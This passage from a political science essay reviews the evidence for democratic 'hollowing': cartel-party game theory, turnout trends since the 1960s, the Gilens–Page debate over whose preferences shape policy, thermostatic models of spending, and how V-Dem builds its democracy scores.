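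### Whether rivals can sustain collusion

Kitschelt (2000), in *Citizens, politicians, and party cartellization*, also doubts that a cartel could hold together. He argues that parties which cooperate face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they kept it.

Suppose that two equally strong parties, A and B, have agreed to stay silent on an issue that many voters care about. Winning office is worth 6 to each party and losing is worth 0. If both stay silent, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 3. Campaigning on the issue reduces a party's payoff by 2, because it has to fund the campaign and keep an awkward promise. If only one party campaigns on the issue, that party is certain to win. The middle column of the table shows the resulting payoffs, with A's first. All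 the numbers are illustrative.

| What the parties do | If losing is worth 0 | If losing is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| A campaigns, B stays silent | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |
| A stays silent, B campaigns | 0, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Both campaign | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B stays silent, A gets 4 by campaigning and 3 by staying silent. If B campaigns, A gets 1 by campaigning and 0 by staying silent. A therefore does better by campaigning whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both campaign and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent. On this reasoning, competition between its members destroys the cartel even without outside pressure.

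Katz and Mair's 1995 article already contains a possible reply, which is that losing now does a party less harm. The last column shows the payoffs if subsidies and shared appointments make losing worth 4. A party that breaks the silence alone now gets 4, but it could expect 5 by staying silent. Silence is also the better choice if the other party campaigns. In general, a party gains by breaking the agreement only if (W − L)/2 > C, where W is the value of winning, L is the value of losing and C is what the party gives up by campaigning on the issue. Kitschelt's objection holds if politicians still badly want to win. Subsidies make winning less urgent, but a defeated minister still loses her office and her power over policy.

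Repeated elections can also sustain an agreement. Even when losing is worth 0, a party that breaks the agreement by campaigning on the issue gains only 1 at the first election. If its rival then campaigns on the issue too, the party that broke the agreement loses 2 at every later election. Both parties will keep to the agreement as long as they value each election at least a third as much as the one before. The Swedish model relies on the same threat of retaliation.

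The threat works only if both parties expect to take turns in office. Katz and Mair noticed this in Britain, where Labour had lost four elections in a row by 1992. Labour grew more supportive of proportional representation, which would have broken the two large parties' hold on office, and the Conservatives became less willing to share honours and appointments with Labour.

Neither reply deals with new parties. A newcomer has no share of the benefits to lose and may exist because of the issue that the others avoid. Kitschelt argues that established parties cannot sideline or absorb such challengers and have to adjust to their demands. Katz and Mair had accepted in 1995 that a cartel cannot suppress outside opposition and that trying to exclude newcomers gives them a grievance to campaign on. But they saw cartels as a recent and growing development, while Kitschelt thought that the age of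 cartel parties, if there had ever been one, was ending.

### Mair's growing pessimism

In 1995 Katz and Mair argued that parties were adapting, and in some ways becoming stronger, rather than declining. They said that critics wrongly took the mass party as the standard. Andeweg shows that Mair later moved far from this view. In papers published from 2005 onwards, Mair called his earlier interpretation "far too sanguine" and argued that parties were failing, and popular democracy with them. He expected checks and balances to remain, but without parties to connect them to the people, and called this the "hollowing" of Western democracy.

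The one hopeful development Mair saw was that parties in most of Europe were forming two opposing blocs, which made it easier for voters to throw a government out. He still rejected this as a remedy, because voters would be choosing between teams of leaders whose policies differed less and less. By his last papers, the cartel had almost disappeared from his explanation. He now saw the main problem as the conflict between responding to voters and governing responsibly, which meant honouring outside obligations and past commitments.

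Andeweg objects that Mair ended up judging democracy by the standard he had rejected in 1995. If parties fail to represent people because they no longer have a distinct social base and ideology, the mass party is the measure of success. Mair wrote that until at least the 1970s politics had belonged to the citizen. Andeweg replies that others would say party elites in those years mobilised their followers from above. He also argues that a voter who changes parties may have become indifferent, as Mair thought, or may have started to choose on policies and performance after years of voting by class or religion.

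Mair often quoted the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1942 that modern democracy is unthinkable without parties. Andeweg regards this as an untested assumption. When universal suffrage arrived, many people doubted that representative government could work on that scale, and few foresaw that parties would make it possible. Something equally unforeseen might replace them. He also points out that the mass party was a European institution and that parties in the Americas, Asia and Africa developed differently.

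His criticism is strongest against Mair's claim that the malaise had become permanent, because no record of party decline could prove that. It is weaker against the worry about policy choice. Voters who can dismiss a government still have little control over policy if its replacement would do the same things, even if mass parties never gave them more control.

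## Long-run records of turnout, party loyalty and membership

Mair's conclusion that Western democracy was hollowing out rests on records that many countries have kept since the 1960s or earlier. In these records, turnout, party membership and voters' loyalty to parties had fallen by the 2000s, and the share of votes that changed hands between elections had risen. But the most thorough study of turnout attributes much of the decline to changes that have little to do with a loss of popular control, and turnout has risen again in several countries since 2024.

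### Mair's argument in *Ruling the Void*

In his 2006 essay *Ruling the Void*, Mair argued that democracy was losing its popular component and becoming "democracy without a demos", that is, without a people. He died in 2011, and an editor assembled the 2013 book of the same name from his draft chapters and papers, as Tribune's *How the Centre Killed Democracy* (2024) explains. The book opens with the sentence "The age of party democracy has passed", which Streeck quotes in *The Politics of Exit*.

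In Mair's account, citizens and politicians withdrew from each other. Citizens voted less often and left their parties, while politicians moved away from party members and closer to the state, as the cartel party thesis describes. Each retreat encouraged the other, since leaders with few members gain little by listening to them, and members who feel ignored have little reason to stay. The London Review of Books' review of the book, *Ruling the Void*, gives examples from Britain's Labour Party. Tony Blair said in 2000 that he had never really been in politics. When a Labour conference overwhelmingly backed a proposal to link pensions to average earnings, Gordon Brown, then finance minister, replied that it was for the country to judge.

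Mair's four numerical indicators all describe citizens, so the case that elites withdrew too depends more on examples like these. One indicator, volatility, is the share of the vote that moves between parties from one election to the next. Researchers add up every party's gain or loss in percentage points and divide by two, because one party's gain is another's loss. Another indicator, party identification, is a lasting sense of attachment to a party, which researchers measure by asking people directly in surveys.

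| Indicator | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout in national elections, all democracies | Over 77% in the late 1960s | 67% after 2010 |
| Volatility in Western Europe | Below 10% on average until the 1980s | Nearly 13% in the 1990s; about 24% in Germany in 2025 |
| British voters who identify very strongly with a party | Over 40% in 1964 | About 10% in 2005 |
| Party members as a share of the electorate | About 14% in ten West European countries in the early 1960s | 4.7% in 27 European countries in the late 2000s |

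The two membership figures cover different countries. Ingrid van Biezen, Mair and Thomas Poguntke calculated the later one in *Going, going, ... gone?* (2012), and it includes formerly communist countries where few people joined the new parties. But individual parties also shrank. Germany's Social Democrats had over a million members in 1976 and fewer than 400,000 by the early 2020s. In the United States, more than 40 per cent of adults told Gallup in the mid-2020s that they were independents, though most lean towards one party and usually vote for it.

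### Why turnout fell

*The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout* (Kostelka and Blais, 2021) uses data on 1,421 national elections that were held between 1945 and 2017 and met democratic standards. It also uses 314,071 responses to post-election surveys from an international project and from long-running American, British and Canadian studies.

In 18 established democracies tracked from the 1960s to the 2010s, turnout fell by about 1.5 percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, by nearly seven points between the 1980s and the 2000s, and hardly at all after that. Mair's essay appeared at the end of the period of steepest decline.

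Kostelka and Blais then compared each country with itself over time to test explanations for the decline in turnout. They left out elections in which the state punished abstention, because turnout in those had barely changed. One explanation was that unions and parties had lost members and could no longer bring people to the polls. Another was that governments had lowered the voting age to 18, so people faced their first election before they were ready to acquire the habit of voting. They also tested income inequality and economic globalisation. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with turnout. Party competition did, and more people voted when the race was close or the winner came near an absolute majority, but it explained little of the decline.

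The evidence supported two other explanations. The more important is that people who grow up in an affluent society are less likely to see voting as a duty. Kostelka and Blais counted people as members of an "affluent generation" if they were born after their country reached Britain's 1960 income per head, $12,000 in 2011 prices, however poor they were themselves. After allowing for age, these people had a 62 per cent chance of voting in the international surveys, compared with 68 per cent for older generations. The researchers also tried thresholds from $6,000 to $18,000, and the gap was widest at $12,000.

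The other explanation is that countries now elect more bodies. French citizens could vote in three elections on average in the three years before the 1978 parliamentary election, and in nine in the three years before the 2017 one. Voters tire of frequent elections, parties have to spread their money and volunteers more thinly, and each body matters less when it shares power with others.

To work out how much each factor contributed to the decline, Kostelka and Blais estimated what turnout in the 2010s would have been if these factors had kept their 1960s values. In their model, turnout would be 6.8 percentage points lower in an electorate made up entirely of affluent generations than in one with none. These generations' share of the electorate rose from zero to 44 per cent, which accounts for about 3 of the 8 points lost. This is the cautious estimate, which, unlike the generous one, allows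 for unknown influences that affected all the countries in a given decade.

| Source of the 8-point decline | Cautious estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generational change | 2.9 points (36%) | 4.5 points (56%) |
| More elected bodies and fewer joint elections | 1.4 points (18%) | 1.7 points (21%) |
| Party competition | 0.5 points (6%) | 1.0 point (13%) |
| Unexplained | 3.2 points (40%) | 0.8 points (10%) |

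The two researchers' summary for The Conversation gave only the higher estimates of how much of the decline generations and elected bodies explain. It did not mention that the cautious model leaves two-fifths of the decline unexplained.

Part of the decline could also come from how turnout is calculated. Most of these figures are percentages of registered voters, so turnout appears to drop if a country registers people who were never likely to vote. Massachusetts' top elections official gave this warning about automatic registration after the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Near record-breaking number of people voted in 2026 midterm elections in Massachusetts* (2026). Using all adults as the base instead would include immigrants who cannot vote. For the United States, Kostelka and Blais used the population eligible to vote, which avoids both problems.

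### Whether voters left because elections decide less

Kostelka and Blais found no sign that turnout fell as foreign investment flows grew, or as parties' programmes became more alike. This counts against the view that globalisation drove voters away by leaving governments with less to decide, although investment flows are a rough measure of what a government is free to do.

The generational explanation partly overlaps with the idea that people stopped voting because they lost influence. Blais and Daniel Rubenson had earlier found, in eight established democracies, that the turnout gap between generations disappeared once they accounted for two attitudes, a sense of civic duty and external efficacy (the belief that politicians respond to people like oneself). Growing up in an affluent society could well weaken the sense of duty, but it is harder to see why it would persuade people that politicians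 ignore them, unless politicians had become less responsive or younger people expected more of them.

The timing is also partly consistent with Mair's view. In the cautious model, about four and a half points of the fall between the 1980s and the 2000s remain after allowing for generations, elected bodies and competition, though the margin of error is wide. American data fit Kostelka and Blais's explanation better. In the United States, the generations they class as affluent begin with people born in 1941, who first voted in the 1960s, when by most accounts parties were still strong. But the gap between generations is also smallest there, at 3.1 points, compared with 7.6 in Britain and 8.5 in Canada.

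### The return of voters since 2024

About 67 per cent of registered voters took part in the first round of France's 2024 parliamentary election, compared with under 48 per cent two years earlier. The difference was that the far-right National Rally now had a realistic chance of governing. Generational change cannot explain a jump of that size in two years, because the electorate consisted of almost the same people.

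The following year, turnout in Germany reached 82.5 per cent, six points higher than in 2021. Jeanbart, in *Democracy without comfort*, also records 71.6 per cent in the second round of Poland's presidential election, the country's highest for a presidential run-off, and 64.7 per cent in Romania's, about ten points more than in 2019. He reports that turnout rose in all six European Union countries he covers, the others being the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Portugal. The rise in Portugal is doubtful, because its official figure, which includes voters abroad, fell by a point or two from 2024. Germany's turnout was its highest since reunification in 1990, but West Germany had reached 91 per cent in 1972.

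The American midterm elections of November 2026 continued the trend, with 49 per cent of eligible Americans voting, according to a Washington Post report cited in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). The political scientist Michael McDonald, cited in Political Wire's *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (2026), ranks this as the second-highest midterm rate since 1914, behind 2018. It is not directly comparable with the average of 48 per cent since 1980 that Joey C. (2026) gives in *Who shows up to the midterms?*, because that average comes from Census Bureau surveys, in which more people report voting than officials count. In the same surveys, turnout in 2022 was 52 per cent, even though about 12 million fewer people voted that year than in 2026, according to preliminary estimates quoted by the League of Women Voters (2026).

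Jeanbart credits challengers such as Alternative for Germany (AfD) with bringing people back to the polls, both to support them and to oppose them. In Germany, exit-poll estimates suggest that the AfD won over more former non-voters than any other party. In Romania, the nationalist George Simion led the first round by 20 points, then lost the run-off after turnout rose by 11 points. But a challenger alone is not enough to raise turnout. Reform UK won 14 per cent of the British vote in 2024, yet turnout fell to about 60 per cent, the lowest since 2001, in an election that Labour was almost certain to win.

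The United States had no successful new party in 2026, so polarisation between the existing parties is the likelier cause there. In a Pew Research Center survey a month before the midterms, 78 per cent of people backing Democratic candidates and 69 per cent of those backing Republicans said it really mattered which party won Congress (*With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). Kostelka and Blais suggest that polarisation may offset generational decline, although party polarisation had no effect in their own tests. Those tests measured the distance between party programmes, so they do not rule out that American voters turn out because they fear or dislike the other side.

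Local competition also seems to matter. Turnout in Alabama's midterms fell from 43 per cent in 2010 to 38 per cent in 2022 as contests became less competitive, according to PARCA's *Special Congressional Primary Continues Trend of Declining Political Participation in Alabama*. Across the states, turnout in 2026 ranged from 33 per cent in West Virginia to over 63 per cent in Maine, Minnesota and Michigan.

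These elections are hard to reconcile with Mair's belief that the malaise was permanent. They weaken his argument about parties less, because returning voters have not resumed their old party loyalties. Germany's Social Democrats had their worst federal result, 16.4 per cent, in the election with the country's highest turnout for decades. Some parties have recruited quickly, with Germany's Left Party passing 100,000 members in 2025 and Reform UK claiming over 200,000, but these gains are small compared with the losses since the 1960s. Stir to Action's *Ruling the Void* accepts that people are engaged again but calls this "hyper-politics", which it describes as less effective than the popular politics of the past.

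American primaries, in which voters choose a party's candidates, are a partial exception. The Downballot's *Massive primary turnout points to biggest year for Democrats since Watergate* (2026) finds that voting in both parties' midterm primaries has grown much faster than the population since 2014. Primary voters can remove a candidate party leaders prefer, which many dues-paying party members in Europe cannot do.

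### Who stays at home

The same groups can be left out even when overall turnout is high. In Kostelka and Blais's survey data, the odds of voting were nearly twice as high for people in the richest fifth as for those in the poorest fifth, after allowing for age, education and other differences. European studies they cite found that turnout had fallen most among less educated people. Their explanation is that less educated people tend to be less interested in politics, so their voting had depended more on a sense of duty, which has weakened.

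Young people also vote less. Only about 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 voted in the 2022 midterms, down from 31 per cent in 2018, according to early estimates in The Fulcrum's *Young voters participated in midterm elections at near record rate*. But CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, reports that the generation born since the late 1990s has voted at higher rates than earlier ones did at the same age. This does not directly contradict Kostelka and Blais, because their definition puts almost every living American voter in an affluent generation, but it does mean that their theory cannot predict whether American turnout will now rise or fall.

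In 2026 the turnout gap between age groups narrowed in at least two states. Henderson reports in *Young, diverse voters showed up to vote as older voters stayed home* that turnout in Colorado and Georgia rose most among 18- to 25-year-olds and fell among people over 40. In Massachusetts, CBS News found that turnout rose by more than 25 per cent in the relatively poor cities of Lawrence, Springfield, Chelsea and Brockton, and fell slightly in wealthy towns such as Weston and Dover. Town totals do not show which residents voted, and large percentage increases are easier where turnout started low.

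### Apathy, alienation and other ways to take part

People who abstain may be apathetic, with little interest in politics, or alienated, which means they care but expect no party to respond. Mair at first emphasised indifference. Post-democracy theories depend on many abstainers being alienated, because citizens who have lost interest might have had plenty of influence if they had wanted it.

Kostelka and Blais found in earlier research that people's satisfaction with democracy before an election did not predict whether they voted. Voters were more satisfied afterwards, so a survey taken only after an election can make an effect of voting look like its cause. Dissatisfied people can also vote in large numbers. *Cost of living, corruption top issues and voters deeply unhappy with Trump* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a 2026 poll in which roughly three-quarters of American voters described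 themselves as angry or dissatisfied with the state of the country. General discontent therefore explains abstention poorly. Given Blais and Rubenson's results, the belief that politicians do not listen explains it better. The sudden return of French voters also suggests that many abstainers had been paying attention.

Other scholars think the focus on voting and membership misses most of what citizens now do politically. Pippa Norris argued in *Democratic Phoenix* (2002) that political activity had moved from parties and unions to petitions, boycotts, demonstrations and the internet. Russell Dalton, in *Citizenship Norms and the Expansion of Political Participation* (2008), attributed a similar change in the United States to new ideas of what a good citizen does. People who stress duties such as obeying the law tend to vote, while those who stress forming their own opinions and helping others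 are more drawn to direct action.

This is a good reply to the claim that citizens have become passive, but it does not show that people who stopped voting have found another way to be heard. Studies cited by Kostelka and Blais found that protesters are more likely than others to vote and that abstainers typically do not protest. Online activity seems to have a similar bias. Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady found in *Weapon of the Strong?* (2010) that richer and better-educated Americans took part in politics more online, as they did offline.

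Direct action also cannot by itself remove anyone from office. In 2019 over six million people signed a petition on the British Parliament's website to cancel the country's departure from the European Union, more than had signed any earlier petition there. The government refused within days, and Parliament debated the petition without a binding vote.

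## Statistical tests of whose preferences policy follows

Political scientists have tested whether governments still do what citizens want, which records of turnout and party membership cannot show, by comparing survey answers on hundreds of proposals with what governments later did. The best-known of these studies concluded that average Americans have almost no influence over federal policy. Its critics have shown that the data cannot support such a strong claim, but they have not shown that average Americans have substantial influence.

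### Gilens and Page's test

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page used 1,779 national survey questions from between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. From the answers, they estimated support among people on the median income, whom they treat as average citizens, and among people at the 90th income percentile, whom they call affluent. They also measured how many powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed each change, and recorded whether the government adopted it within four years.

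Their main model predicts the chance of adoption from all three at once:

Chance of adoption = a + 0.03M + 0.76A + 0.56I

M is support among average citizens, A is support among the affluent, I is the balance of interest groups for and against, and a is a constant. Each variable runs from 0, the lowest value in the data, to 1, the highest. A coefficient is the rise in the predicted chance of adoption when its variable goes from lowest to highest and the other two stay the same. The rise is 76 percentage points for the affluent and 3 points for average citizens, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Gilens and Page left out the affluent and the interest groups, the rise for average citizens was 64 points, so including those groups removed nearly all of average citizens' apparent influence.

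If support for a proposal among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 per cent, its predicted chance of adoption rises from 18 to 45 per cent. The predicted chance stays at about 30 per cent however many average citizens support the proposal. Interest groups also matter. The predicted chance is 16 per cent when five groups strongly oppose a change and 47 per cent when groups strongly favour it. Business groups as a whole had more influence than mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute.

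The Americans Gilens and Page call affluent had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They argue that the truly rich have similar but more distinctive views, so their test probably understates the power of the elite. Peter Enns, one of their main critics, points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that much and are unlikely to dominate American politics. Crouch's thesis is about large companies and senior politicians, so the result for interest groups is more relevant to it than the comparison of incomes.

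The model also explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Much of the rest may come from the difficulty of passing anything in Washington, which affects the affluent too. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43 per cent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) found in the same data that changes passed 52 per cent of the time when at least 80 per cent of the affluent supported them, and 47 per cent of the time when at least 80 per cent of people on median incomes did.

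### Getting one's way without having influence

Suppose that average and affluent citizens agree on 90 of 100 proposals, and the government always follows the affluent. Average citizens get their way 90 times but have no influence, because the government would act the same way if they changed their minds and the affluent did not. In another country with the same opinions, the government might always follow average citizens, who would then get their way 100 times. A researcher could tell the two governments apart only by looking at the ten proposals on which the groups disagree.

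In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals (89.6 per cent) and disagreed on the other 185.

| Who favoured the change | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent for, middle against (107 proposals) | 40 (affluent win) | 67 (middle wins) |
| Middle for, affluent against (78 proposals) | 20 (middle wins) | 58 (affluent win) |

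The affluent won 98 times and the middle 87 times, or 53 per cent against 47. This is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that citizens who disagree with economic elites or organised interests "generally lose". The affluent also won changes in both ideological directions. Of those that Branham and colleagues could classify, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including wider access to an abortion pill.

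But counting wins makes the middle look more powerful than it was, because most proposals fail and the middle opposed more of them than the affluent did. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted 60 of the 185 proposals at random, the middle would have won about 98 times on average and the affluent about 87. Adoption rates are a fairer comparison. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured. Branham and colleagues report that this difference is just statistically significant. It suggests an advantage for the affluent, though a much smaller one than Gilens and Page's coefficients imply.

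Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argues that middle-income and affluent people often get similar results from policy even when their levels of support differ. Suppose that 72 per cent of the middle and 60 per cent of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52 and 40 per cent want a higher minimum wage. The gap is 12 points on both issues, but a politician who listened to either group would put schools first. Enns then estimated what would happen if policy followed the middle as closely as it supposedly follows the affluent, and ignored the affluent altogether. For about two-thirds of the proposals on which the groups differed by more than ten points, the estimated chance of adoption stayed within the margin of error of the original estimate.

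Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that he had always distinguished influence from congruence and had never claimed that average citizens always lose. Enns's result may explain why average citizens don't rebel, but it does not show that they have any power. People who get what they want only because the affluent want it too would have no protection if the affluent changed their minds.

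### Whether the data can separate the groups

The disagreement over influence is about whether a statistical model can separate the effects of two groups whose preferences nearly always rise and fall together. The correlation between the preferences of middle-income and affluent citizens is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Bashir tested the model on artificial data in which he set the coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 per cent of his trials, the model still estimated average citizens' influence as practically zero.

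Gilens answered that correlated variables make estimates less precise but do not bias them, and that his margins of error already allowed for this. He also found two faults in the simulation. Bashir had unintentionally reduced the coefficient when he converted his artificial outcomes to yes or no. Bashir had then kept only the roughly 5 per cent of his artificial datasets that resembled the real data in certain respects, and in these the influence of average citizens was unusually weak. Without these two steps, the misleading result appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Gilens's argument is stronger, although his rerun left out the yes-or-no outcomes that the real data contain. If only one dataset in twenty resembles the real one when average citizens have substantial influence, that is some evidence that they have less.

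His reply did not address another weakness, the way he and Page corrected for survey error. The wording of a question can raise or lower support in both groups at once, making them appear to agree more than they do. Gilens and Page estimated the size of this effect and removed it, which reduced the correlation between the groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) finds that their results depend on this correction and that it is almost certainly too large, so some of the agreement they removed may have been real.

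Gilens had also used a simpler test, which kept only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. When he compared the affluent with people at the 10th percentile, he found a clear relationship between policy and the preferences of the affluent (a coefficient of 0.46) and none for the poor (0.02). Enns argues that this is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The invented figures below show how this can happen, with the same number of proposals in each row.

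| Who is keener on the proposals | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Within each pair of rows, adoption is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But across all four rows, the government adopts 40 per cent of proposals whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support them, so the poor seem to have no influence. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two kinds of proposal in the real data, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

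This does not prove that the poor have influence. The share adopted in the invented table also rises with support among the affluent, from 30 to 40 to 50 per cent, so a government that listened only to them could have produced every row. Enns acknowledges the same problem in the real data. In one of his simulations the government ignored the poor, yet his corrected test still indicated that it responded to them. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group policy follows.

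The method has produced other implausible results. Applied to the same surveys, it suggests that federal policy ignored women, who are over half of the electorate, as well as Democrats and independents. These results are a good reason to doubt that median voters have no influence at all.

Enns therefore tested the public as a whole against interest groups, and found that policy followed both. The newsletter Strength In Numbers concludes from his work that policy loosely follows public opinion, and that it is false and discouraging to tell people their government ignores them. But the public includes the affluent, and the income groups' views are so similar that Enns would probably have found much the same if the government had listened only to the richest tenth. Gilens and Page had called some of the criticism sensible but stood by their central finding in a general reply that Election Law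 Blog reproduced some years before this study.

Party is easier to study than income because partisans disagree more than income groups do. Enns (2015) found that from 1999 to 2004, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, policy followed the preferences of strong Republicans and had no clear relationship with those of strong Democrats. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent. When party and income conflicted, senators tended to side with their party. This evidence suggests that many citizens don't get the policies they want because their party is out of power, which is how elections are supposed to work.

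### Evidence from other countries

If campaign donations explained unequal responsiveness, the inequality should be weaker in countries where private money matters less. Germany is a useful case because its parties receive large state subsidies and its incomes are more equal than those in the United States. *Not Just Money* (2021) and earlier papers by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared public opinion with political decisions on roughly 750 proposals from 1980 to 2013. When social groups disagreed, decisions tended to follow the preferences of the better-off and had no relationship, or even a negative one, with those of the poor. Other studies have found similar inequality in the Netherlands and Norway.

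These results make it unlikely that American campaign finance is the whole explanation. Two other causes may also contribute: members of parliament in all these countries are much better educated than the average voter, and poorer citizens vote less. But much of the European research compares groups on issues where their preferences diverge, as Gilens did, and Enns argues that his criticism of this method applies there too. A flaw in the shared method would produce similar findings across countries, so their agreement does not show that the findings are correct.

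In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell (2024) compared policy with public opinion in dozens of countries. Policy matched the preferences of richer citizens slightly more often than those of poorer ones, which fits the small advantage that Branham and colleagues found in the United States. Both studies measured congruence between policy and preferences, not influence over policy.

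### Whether inequality has grown

A theory of decline also requires governments to have treated citizens more equally in the past, but Gilens and Page combined 22 years of surveys in a single model, so their main result can't show change over time. If average citizens already had no influence in 1981, they may never have had much.

Gilens's book *Affluence and Influence* (2012) extends the analysis back to the 1960s with surveys from Lyndon Johnson's presidency. He found that policy followed public preferences less closely under Johnson, whose party had large majorities in Congress, than in George W. Bush's first years in office, when the parties were almost level. This is hard to square with the view that democracy was strongest in the decades after the war. It also suggests that close competition between parties may affect how closely policy follows public preferences more than the period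 does.

Money in politics has changed as post-democracy theories predict. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* reports that wealthy Americans' share of political contributions has risen nearly fivefold, and that politicians who receive more from them are more likely to vote in their interests. This is a reason to expect responsiveness to become more unequal, but contributions are only one influence on policy. By contrast, research on taxes and benefits in rich democracies finds that the middle class's power over fiscal policy has stayed remarkably stable even as market incomes have become more unequal, with little sign that global capital increasingly constrains governments. The available studies therefore do not establish that responsiveness has become more unequal, and they cover too few years before 1980 to rule it out.

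### The thermostatic model

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien study change over time in a different way. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), they compare public opinion with government spending year by year in the United States, Britain and Canada. They treat the public as a thermostat. When spending is lower than people want, they call for more, and when the government provides it they call for less. Two equations describe the process, one for each side:

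Rₜ = a + bPₜ + cWₜ + eₜ

ΔPₜ = d + gRₜ₋₁ + hGₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In the first equation, Rₜ is the public's relative preference in year t, which researchers can measure as the percentage of people who say the government spends too little on something minus the percentage who say it spends too much. Pₜ is the level of spending, and Wₜ stands for other things that affect how much spending people want, such as a foreign threat in the case of defence. The coefficients b and c measure the effects of Pₜ and Wₜ, a is a constant, and eₜ covers whatever the equation leaves out. If the public behaves like a thermostat, b is negative, because higher spending reduces the demand for more.

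The second equation describes the government. ΔPₜ is the change in spending from the previous year. Rₜ₋₁ is the public's preference in the previous year, used because a budget takes time to prepare. Gₜ₋₁ shows which party was in power that year, and h is the effect of that on spending. The constant is d, and uₜ again covers everything else. The most important term is g, which measures how much spending changes in response to public demand. If g is positive, the government is responsive.

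Suppose the public wants health spending of 110 and the government spends 100. If the government closes half the gap each year, spending rises to 105, then 107.5, then 108.75, and public demand for more fades as the gap narrows. American defence spending followed this pattern in the early 1980s. In 1980, over half of Americans said the country spent too little on defence. Spending then rose quickly, and within two or three years fewer than a third still said so.

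Soroka and Wlezien found this pattern in all three countries, though not equally in every area of spending. It is some of the best evidence against a general loss of responsiveness. It also counts against the idea that politicians manufacture the opinions they then follow. If they did, support for further increases should rise after a government raises spending, but it usually falls.

The model does not show whose preferences policy follows. Enns notes that income groups tend to change their minds in parallel, so a government that followed only the affluent would seem to follow everyone. Wlezien and Soroka, in a chapter of *Who Gets Represented?* (edited by Enns and Wlezien), found that politicians' responses to different income groups could be surprisingly even-handed, but parallel opinions make this finding hard to interpret too. A positive g also shows only that spending moves in the direction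 people want, so the government could respond to every change in opinion and still spend far less than the public would like.

The evidence comes mostly from large budget items such as defence, health and welfare, which pollsters ask about regularly and most people understand. Crouch's thesis is more about areas such as banking rules and public contracts, where few people have a settled opinion and companies lobby hard. A government could respond well to voters on hospitals and hardly at all on bank regulation, and tests of the thermostatic model would show only its response on hospitals.

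## Expert scores of democracy behind intact procedures

Statistical tests can compare policy with public opinion only on questions that pollsters have asked. Specialists who know a country well can judge other things, such as whether its parliament investigates ministers in practice. The largest collection of such judgements belongs to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its scores show considerable democratic backsliding, but they contain very little about whether elected governments still make the important decisions.

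### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how far the government censors the media, rather than how democratic a country is. Most of the experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate. They choose each answer from a short scale on which V-Dem has described every step. Typically five or more experts rate each item, according to V-Dem's steering committee.

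A statistical model then combines the experts' answers. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model allows for some experts being stricter than others, since one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 3. It also gives less weight to an expert who often sees improvement where the others see decline. Each score comes with a margin of uncertainty, which is usually wider where the experts disagree.

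The Electoral Democracy Index has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Two of them, the share of citizens who have the right to vote and whether officials are elected, are based on facts. The other three, which cover clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression, are based mostly on expert ratings. V-Dem combines the parts once by adding them and once by multiplying them, then averages the two results.

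Each of the project's other main indices combines the electoral index with another component. The liberal index adds the rule of law and judicial and parliamentary checks on the executive. The table summarises the remaining three, using the indicator list that V-Dem (2026) published in March.

| Index | What it adds to electoral democracy |
|---|---|
| Participatory | Active civil society groups, referendums, elected local and regional government |
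| Deliberative | Politicians who give reasons, appeal to the common good, consult widely and respect counterarguments |
| Egalitarian | Equal protection of rights, equal access to power, equal distribution of resources such as education and health |

The deliberative index comes close to measuring Crouch's complaint that politics has become a spectacle. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that deliberation worsened in 26 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. But the index doesn't show who made a decision, since a government can give good reasons for one that somebody else made.

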